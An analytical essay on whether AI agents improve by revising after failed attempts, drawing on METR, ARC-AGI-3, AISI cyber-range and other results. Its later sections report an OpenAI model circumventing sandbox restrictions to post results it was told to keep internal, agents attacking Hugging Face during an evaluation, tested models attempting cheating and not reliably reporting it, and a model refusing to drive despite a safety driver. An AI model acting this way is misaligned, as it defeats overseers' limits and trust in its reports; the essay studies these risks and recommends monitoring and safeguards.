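The history is also more valuable if the failure revealed something a fresh agent wouldn't know. In the cup example, three pictures show the gripper closing three centimetres short. A clean restart would discard that measurement, and most new attempts would probably fall short again. If a program fails because of a typo, the agent loses almost nothing by restarting.

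Describing the failure without quoting the action can preserve this information while keeping the old command out of the context, as long as the description includes the measurement. The effect of summaries on medical questions in Yen and colleagues' study suggests that descriptions are less suitable for long written answers. For code, the harness can save the files and let the agent open them as needed.

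If it isn't clear which context would help, the experimenter can copy the agent's state after a failure, as Ji and colleagues did. One copy continues with the full transcript, another with only the measured result, and a third with neither. Repeating this over many failures, with the same sampling settings for every copy, would show how often the agent repeats itself and how often it succeeds in each condition. Both measures are necessary because an agent can repeat itself less without succeeding more. In the small-model experiment, the ban cut repeats from 31% to 8%, but the agent solved no additional tasks.

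## Comparing older and newer models

Newer models usually solve more tasks within a few attempts than older ones. This may be because they are better at revising what failed, or only because their first attempts are better. Most published comparisons between model generations don't measure the two separately, so we have to infer from the details which kind of improvement each comparison shows.

### Repeated mistakes by GPT-4 and o1

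In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared how two models failed. They randomly sampled 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, which came out about a year later. They read the transcripts and gave each run one label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
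| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A failure counted as "repeating failed actions" if the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as running the same faulty command. This category included 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at adapting to their mistakes.

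But o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and on a hard task an agent may give up before it gets stuck on one command. o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, twice the share for GPT-4. Because each run got only one label, some of the fall in repetition may reflect this rise in giving up. The two labels together cover 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures (65%) and 18 of o1's 32 (56%), a much smaller difference than for repetition alone.

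The models also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4's harness prompted it for one command at a time. METR gave o1 a different harness because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. Before every action, o1 had to write a plan, propose three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and score all six twice. The harness then ran the command with the best average score. A model that has to propose alternatives before every action will probably repeat itself less, so the harness may partly explain why o1 repeated itself less than GPT-4.

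Some of METR's other examples avoid this problem because both models used the simpler harness. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file and gave up after many failed attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first added code in the wrong place, and its repairs left duplicated methods and indentation errors. It then rewrote the whole file from scratch, which is a real change of approach. But the reviewers didn't count such cases, and they were likely to find some because they had picked kinds of task on which newer models did much better.

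All of this concerns correction within a single run. METR ran each model about eight times per task, which is enough to estimate Pass@K, but each run started fresh, without the record of any earlier one. The data therefore can't show whether o1 would have learned more than GPT-4 from a complete failed attempt.

### Wrong theories in the models of 2026

For newer models, the closest equivalent to METR's labels is *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games. For the analysis, coding agents compared 160 replays with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. It describes common failures but doesn't count them, so we can't compare their frequency with METR's figures.

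The typical failure was keeping a wrong theory of the game, which is harder to spot than repeating a command. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for this to work. The second level required pushing shapes and matching them, but Opus worked from the theory that it had to click each target to "fill" it, and it never recovered.

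GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem. In a game based on mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring but kept comparing the game to others, such as Tetris and Pong, and never settled on a plan. Judged only by changes of strategy, GPT-5.5 would have seemed the better learner, but each model scored below 0.5%.

These descriptions are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a special mode in which the model had to explain its thinking. But the descriptions do show that models from 2026 could still stick with a wrong idea for a whole game, even if they no longer repeated the same faulty command as often as GPT-4 did.

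### A robot dog in August 2025 and June 2026

A robotics test shows how a very large improvement can come mostly from better first attempts. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. It split them into two teams and let only one use Claude (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). That team took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

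In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when it could move on, but gave no other help. The figures for Opus 4.7 are averages over three trials.

| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
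| The four that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five that at least one team finished | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 20 times as fast as the faster team. Ilie and colleagues report that much of its code worked on the first try, unlike either team's, but they don't say how much. It wrote about 1,000 lines, while the team with Claude wrote about 10,000. Opus 4.7 finished five tasks in twelve minutes, which left little time for failed attempts, so most of its speed probably came from writing code that worked the first time.

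Opus 4.7 did recover from at least one poor choice. It picked an outdated algorithm for finding the ball in the camera image, then worked around it. Ilie and colleagues think this is why one trial took much longer on that task.

The newer model still failed at the last task, which was to bring the ball back. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control. To succeed, it would have had to see where the ball had gone, work out how its last command had caused that, and adjust the next one. This task depended on using feedback more than any other part of the project.

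The teams' own programs for fetching the ball also failed, so the failure doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was worse at this than people. With some practice, people could push the ball back using a hand controller. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely write one too, given more time and a better harness, but they haven't tested this.

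We also can't tell how well Opus 4.1 would have revised its work on the later tasks, because it never reached them. An experimenter could find out by starting both models with a working connection to the robot.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 score counts

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. In March 2026, the best score by a general-purpose model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. All four scores came from the standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a different one.

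*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games with at least six levels each. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result. If a person needs 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent gets 25%. It can't get more than 100% by using fewer actions than the person, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize also planned to stop agents at five times the human count, so an agent that would have worked out the rule after that would get nothing.

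A score like this doesn't measure how well a model revises its strategy. Suppose one agent guesses the rule of a level correctly and finishes in 20 actions. Another spends 20 actions on a wrong theory, drops it and finishes in 20 more. The first agent scores 100% and the second 25%, although only the second had to learn from a failure. A newer model could therefore score higher because it corrects wrong theories sooner or because it has fewer of them.

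Reasoning and tool calls that leave the game unchanged don't count as actions, so an agent that considers three theories and rejects two before it moves can score the same as one that thinks of the right theory immediately.

Astra's efficiency suggests that it acted on few wrong theories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Working out a game's rules from so few observations is impressive in-context learning, but it isn't mainly learning from failed attempts.

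Newer models may also start with a better idea of what such games are like. The foundation's paper argues that recent models had probably trained on material from the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The games used for ARC-AGI-3 scores are private, but 25 others are public, and a developer could generate many more like them for training. It is unclear whether such training helped Astra.

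The score gives some information about learning from one level to the next, because later levels combine rules that the player met earlier. But it doesn't show whether an agent learned a rule by failing or understood it at first sight.

### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence of learning on ARC-AGI-3 comes from changing the harness while keeping the same model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning between actions and replaced old messages with a summary. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every action, leaving only the record of moves and some brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. With the two changes, Sol also produced only a sixth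 as much output.

The extra 25 points must depend on what Sol carried forward as it played, because before the first action of a game there is no earlier reasoning to keep and nothing to summarise. Sol may have benefited partly because it could follow a plan without working it out again after every action. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra.

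| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's settings for Sol do. With it, Astra scored about the same at all four levels of effort, so the 99.9% score is not meaningfully better than the 98.4%. In the standard harness, more reasoning before each move seems to have made up for some of the lost memory. This fits the transcripts Liu and colleagues examined, in which Astra abandoned far more correct rules in the standard harness than in one that preserved its reasoning.

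Astra's lead over Sol doesn't depend on the choice of harness. Astra scored 55 points higher in the standard harness (62.7% against 7.8%) and 60 points higher in the harness that kept reasoning (98.6% against 38.3%), although in the second comparison Sol played the public games and Astra the private ones. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would combine the effects of changing the model and changing the harness.

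Companies can also choose a harness that favors their own model. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus had used the official harness and Sol had not. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but found it acceptable as long as companies report their settings and costs.

A harness can do some of the revising for the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Retrodict, which doesn't let an agent act on a theory until the theory reproduces everything recorded so far. The agent therefore has to drop a theory that contradicts its record, even if the model wouldn't have noticed the contradiction. Another custom system, Tycho, had solved all the public games with a perfect score by the end of July, more than a month before Astra's release. An old model in a good harness may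 therefore look better at learning than a new one in a poor harness.

### The driving results by release date

In the driving experiment, only the two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, improved across attempts. Both came out in the first days of September 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 came out in July and August.

This is weak evidence of a trend. Even if release date made no difference, the two models that improved would be the two newest of the four one time in six. The four models came from three companies and were released within about two months of each other, so we can infer little from their release order about which is more advanced.

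Astra and Sol, which both ran in Codex, are the most closely matched pair, but they failed at different points on the course and so had different mistakes to learn from. A fairer test would start the car before the bend where Astra failed and compare how each model drives with and without the same record of a failed attempt there.

Refusals can distort this kind of comparison too. While developing the experiment, Ramabadran and colleagues found that Astra often refused to control a real car, even though Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Telling Astra about the safety driver made it refuse sooner. Astra also didn't drive in any of the 16 conversations with an instruction to call the tools without thinking first, while Sol did.

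Astra, the newer model, refused to drive until the experimenters removed most of the reminders that the car was real. If they had scored an earlier version of the test, Astra would have come last for refusing, however well it could drive. A model that refuses once and then agrees to drive would also appear to have improved enormously. Experimenters should therefore report refusals separately from failed attempts.

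### Training on several attempts

Newer models may plausibly be better at using their failures, because developers can train models to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model gives one answer and gets a reward if that answer is right. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead told the model to try again after a wrong answer and rewarded it for success on any attempt.

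The experimenters trained a small model in this way and compared it with the same model trained on single answers. With one attempt at each test problem, the multi-attempt model got 45.6% right and the single-answer model got 42.3%. With two attempts, they got 52.5% and 43.2%. The multi-attempt model's lead therefore grew from 3.3 points to 9.3, and the extra 6 points came from better use of the second attempt. These are raw improvements rather than iteration gains.

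*Learning to Correct* (2026) shows that the details of training can affect whether a model improves at its first attempt or at correcting it. The paper uses a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average. One version compared each attempt only with others at the same stage, such as second attempts with other second attempts. This raised success on the first attempt. Another version weighted each attempt by how much it mattered to eventual success. This version did best at correcting the first answer on the second attempt and also raised the share of problems solved overall.

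The higher success rate on second attempts may partly reflect which problems reached that stage. The adjusted version does less to improve first answers that the model can already correct later, so more of the problems left for the second attempt may be easy to correct. The rise in overall success doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every problem.

Some training goals don't distinguish between a better start and a better retry at all. *ReAPO* (2026) trains a model to minimise the expected number of failures before its first success. If the model succeeds with probability s₁ on its first attempt and s on every later one, that number is

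(1 − s₁) / s

If s₁ and s are both 50%, the model fails once on average. Raising s₁ to 75% halves this to 0.5, and so does raising s to 100%. A developer who tracked only the number of failures couldn't tell a model that succeeds more often on its first attempt from one that always corrects its first mistake.

The derivation in *ReAPO* also assumes that a wrong attempt affects later ones only by being wrong, not through anything specific the model could learn from it. *ReAPO* calls this assumption overly conservative, since knowing that an answer failed probably helps a model try something different. The assumption simplifies the calculation, but it leaves out much of what we want an agent to learn from a failure.

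*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents across several episodes of the same task and counts the rewards from all of them. This rewards an agent for using early episodes to gather information if that improves its later results. In Minesweeper, the trained agents tried a wider range of moves than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, and performed better. But an agent trained this way might do worse on its first attempt because it is gathering information, so someone who compared only first attempts could wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

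These experiments show that training can improve retries, but companies rarely publish enough about their training to show whether it explains the recent progress of commercial models. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvements rather than an effort to train it for robotics. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, which may be why Sol and Astra do so much worse in a harness that deletes that reasoning.

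### What a sound comparison of generations needs

To find out whether newer models revise better, an experimenter should compare several successive models from the same company, then repeat the comparison with another company's models. A single pair can differ in ways unrelated to a general trend. The tasks should be new to all the models, which in practice means writing them after the newest model's training cutoff.

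The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their novelty. If a newer model solves 95 of 100 tasks on its first attempt, only five failures remain to learn from, and a few lucky retries would decide the result. Opus 4.1's trouble with the robot dog is the opposite problem, because if a model can't begin a task, the experimenter can't see how it would revise its later steps. The best tasks are those that each model solves sometimes, perhaps in 20 to 60% of fresh attempts. If no such tasks exist, the models' abilities may differ too much for a direct comparison, and the experimenter should add a model released between them.

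Each model should run both in a simple harness shared by all the models and in the one its developer recommends. The shared harness controls for differences between harnesses, while the recommended one shows what users would get. If the newer model has a larger iteration gain in both, the harness is unlikely to be the reason. Each model should also retry after its own failures and after a set of recorded failures that is the same for every model.

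Transcript labelers should count repeated actions in all runs, including successful ones. METR sampled only failed runs, so it would have missed an agent that repeated a command five times and then recovered. Every model should also be tested on the same tasks. METR's comparison would have been much stronger if o1 and GPT-4 had been run on the same tasks in the same harness.

Companies withdraw old models, so experimenters can't delay these comparisons indefinitely. When Kwa and colleagues prepared their paper, the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, and they had to use the closest substitutes. To find out in 2028 whether models have become better at learning from failure, experimenters will need sequential and fresh attempts by 2026 models, which they should record while those models are still available.

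## What revision after failure changes for deployment and safety testing

People who use agents usually let them try again, and so would someone using one to break into a computer network. A first-attempt score can therefore understate both how useful and how dangerous an agent is.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, according to AISI's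 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs.

If the model has a 30% chance of finishing each run, its chance of finishing at least one of three independent runs is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. Using the 30% as the chance that an attacker with three tries would succeed would therefore understate that chance by more than half. At 60% per run, the chance of finishing at least one of three runs is 94%.

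Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a single run is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in three runs could be from 19% to 96%. Even if the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, which the earlier one had never finished.

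The 66% still depends on every run starting afresh. An agent that fails at step 25 has learned a lot about the network, and if it kept the record, it could repeat the earlier steps quickly and have more of its budget left for the rest. It could also go back to the same dead end. If its chance of success rose to 50% after the first failure, it would succeed within three attempts 82.5% of the time, compared with 43% if the chance fell to 10%. Independent runs can't show which is closer to the truth.

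Failed attempts also had no consequences in the simulation. AISI notes that the network had no active defenders, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. Suppose that on a real network each failed attempt had a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker making up to three attempts would succeed only 44% of the time.

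### Long runs and fresh runs

The score also depends on the token budget for each run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens per run, and its average progress was still increasing at that limit. AISI treats such a score as a lower bound.

A long run can contain many small retries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In some runs the models received only a verdict or partial score after each answer, and in others they received no feedback. The researchers also tested splitting the same number of tokens across ten shorter, independent runs.

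| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting within a run | Further gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 10.4 points | 6.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14.2 points | 28.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 14.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 points | 18.9 points |

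The gains from resubmitting are raw improvements, so they include any benefit from simply trying again. That benefit probably explains part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where fresh runs helped a lot. But the models also used the verdicts on their answers there. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they didn't.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into shorter runs. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test included only twelve problems. Each short run had only a tenth of the tokens, so this doesn't show that fresh full-length attempts wouldn't help. But an evaluator who relies on many short, independent runs may underestimate new models more than old ones.

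### What a failed attempt costs

When an agent fails in a simulation or on a set of software tests, somebody resets the task and loses a little time and money. In driving, surgery and payments, a single failure can cause harm. A surgical robot that cuts in the wrong place can't try again from the starting state. Ten failures were acceptable in the driving experiment only because a safety driver stopped the car each time.

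Suppose two agents each cost $2 per attempt and can make up to three attempts at a task. One learns from its failures, so its chance of success rises from 30% on the first attempt to 60% on the second and 80% on the third. The other agent has a 60% chance on every attempt.

| | Agent that learns | Agent that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Success within three attempts | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.98 | 1.56 |
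| Average number of failures | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Average cost if failures are free | $3.96 | $3.12 |
| Average cost if each failure costs $500 | $522 | $315 |

The agents look equally good on Seq@3. If they repair software and the tests catch every mistake, their costs differ by less than a dollar. But if they send payments and a wrong payment loses $500, the agent that learns costs about $200 more per task because it fails more often before succeeding.

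A simple rule shows whether one more attempt is worth making. If an attempt costs c, a failure costs a further d and a success is worth v, the attempt pays for itself when its chance of success is above

(c + d) / (v + d)

If a success is worth $40, the threshold is 5% when failures cost nothing and 93% when each costs $500. Neither agent should send payments on its own, and the one that learns would still be below the threshold on its third attempt.

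Making failures reversible changes the answer. Suppose a person checks each payment before it goes out, at a cost of $10, and catches 99% of the wrong ones. An attempt now costs $12 and a failure $5 on average, so the threshold falls to 38%. The learning agent's success rate is below that on its first attempt, but over three attempts the agent still nets about $9 per task, because a rejected payment costs little and makes the next attempt better. The simple rule leaves out this value of learning, which is one reason to let agents make mistakes in settings where failures cost little.

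An agent can therefore practise in a simulation or on a copy of the real accounts before it acts. The relevant score is then how often it succeeds on its first attempt at the real task after practising. The practice has to resemble the real task closely, because the lessons agents write down often transfer poorly to new tasks.

### Persistence as a help and a hazard

An agent that revises well needs less supervision for ordinary errors. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it repairs 30 of those failures itself, a person has to handle only 10 instead of 40 and can give each one more attention.

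However, the same habit of trying another way can lead an agent to bypass a limit it should have respected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. When earlier models reached a limit of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post some results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around the sandbox's restrictions, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

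OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model until it had built new tests and safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI found that the agents' out-of-bounds behaviour could become more likely on harder tasks and over longer periods of work.

These accounts come from one company, and they don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. The harness also seems to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the harness and instructions from its coding product reduced its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its level with a simpler prompt. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is roughly right, an agent can be persistent without being dangerous.

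A permission error and a failed test both enter the agent's context as text reporting that an action didn't work. A failed test gives information about the program, while a permission error usually reflects somebody's decision about what the agent may do. An agent trained to turn failures into successes may look for a way around both.

### How many retries to allow

Where a failed attempt does little harm, the limit on attempts should depend on how quickly the gains run out. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, models that received feedback made 90% of their gains by the third submission on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by the fifth on Terminal-Bench and by the thirteenth on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, models took 14 submissions to make 90% of their gains on Terminal-Bench.

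These counts depend partly on the experiment's stopping rule. A second model ended a run when it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent, so the experiment could not measure any later improvement. On SWE-Bench Pro with verdicts, 69% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31% in repetition, while only 0.3% used up their tokens. For software repair, three or four submissions and a rule against repetition are therefore a sensible starting point, which users can adjust for their own tasks.

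Yen and colleagues calculate the share of a model's total gain that came on the last allowed attempt. In the configurations they compared on DKR, the share was 0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A large share would suggest that the limit on attempts was too low, but 7% and 10% each amount to one task out of 30.

The user can also spend the money on a longer attempt instead of a retry. In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so every further point costs more than the last. If runs end because the tokens run out, a longer run is worth trying first. If they end with the agent repeating itself, more tokens alone will probably achieve little.

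When a failure would do lasting harm, the agent should get only one attempt by default, and a person should approve the step that can't be undone before the agent takes it. A second attempt should count as a new decision, because the situation has changed.

### When to stop or hand over

An agent should hand over to a person when it has used up its retries, when it repeats itself, or when its next step is irreversible and nobody has approved it. It should also stop if the result contradicts its explanation of the failure and it has no new explanation to test. The handover should include what the agent tried, what happened and what state it has left things in, so that the person doesn't have to work this out before helping.

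Checking single actions can miss a problem that builds up over many steps, each of which looks harmless. OpenAI's new monitor for its long-running model therefore checks the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. Under a stricter rule for the most serious alerts in its research systems, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default makes sense because a needless pause usually does less harm than letting a real problem continue.

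In control tasks, the machine has to reach a safe state before a person takes over. Someone who takes control of a moving car needs time to understand the situation, so the agent should brake first, or somebody should already be watching.

### Errors that are not obstacles

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed. The same test works for retries, so an agent may look for another route after an error as long as that route is within its task and permissions.

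| What the agent meets | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A failed test, a missing file or a crash | Revise and retry within its budget |
| A limit on the number of requests | Wait for the stated time, without switching accounts |
| A permission error or a blocked connection | Leave that route and ask whoever controls access |
| A person's refusal or a rejected approval | Accept it, without rewording the request or asking someone else |
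| An emergency stop or a safety driver's braking | Stay stopped until a person restarts it |

Some permission errors are accidents. For example, a user may have forgotten to share a folder and would happily share it if asked. The agent usually can't tell an accident from a deliberate restriction, but asking causes only a short delay.

Written instructions alone are a weak safeguard. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, although training improved this. The harness can enforce the limit instead, for example by ending the attempt after a permission error. OpenAI also offers a mode where a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions before the action runs, and either blocks it or asks the user.

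Clearing the context creates a further risk because it removes the record that someone refused the agent's request. On its next attempt, the agent may repeat the request or find another route without knowing about the refusal. A harness that clears or summarises the context should therefore carry over every refusal and restriction in full.

### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators should publish Pass@K and Seq@K at several token budgets, along with first-attempt success. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, over a wide range. The two results for Mythos Preview suggest that the exact checkpoint also matters.

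The evaluator should also say how the agent or its user would know which attempt had worked. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run without feedback as solved if any of its answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Someone asking for medical advice would probably get the last answer, so scoring the best one would overstate how well the agent served them.

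The Last Ones still lacks an experiment comparing three attempts by a model that has its earlier failures on record with three fresh runs by the same model. Reliably distinguishing success rates of 82.5% and 66% would take roughly 100 series of each kind, and a single series could use 300 million tokens. Counting completed steps instead would require fewer runs.

Reports should give the number of failures before each success and the consequences those failures would have had outside the test. An attack that succeeds on the third attempt after setting off two alarms is less of a threat to a defended network than one that succeeds quietly on the first.

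Finally, an evaluator should record how often the agent met a limit in each attempt and what it did next. This record should come from the harness's logs, because every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. A test with one attempt per task can easily miss such behaviour. If an agent has a 1% chance of crossing a limit in each attempt, a user who allows 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing it happen.
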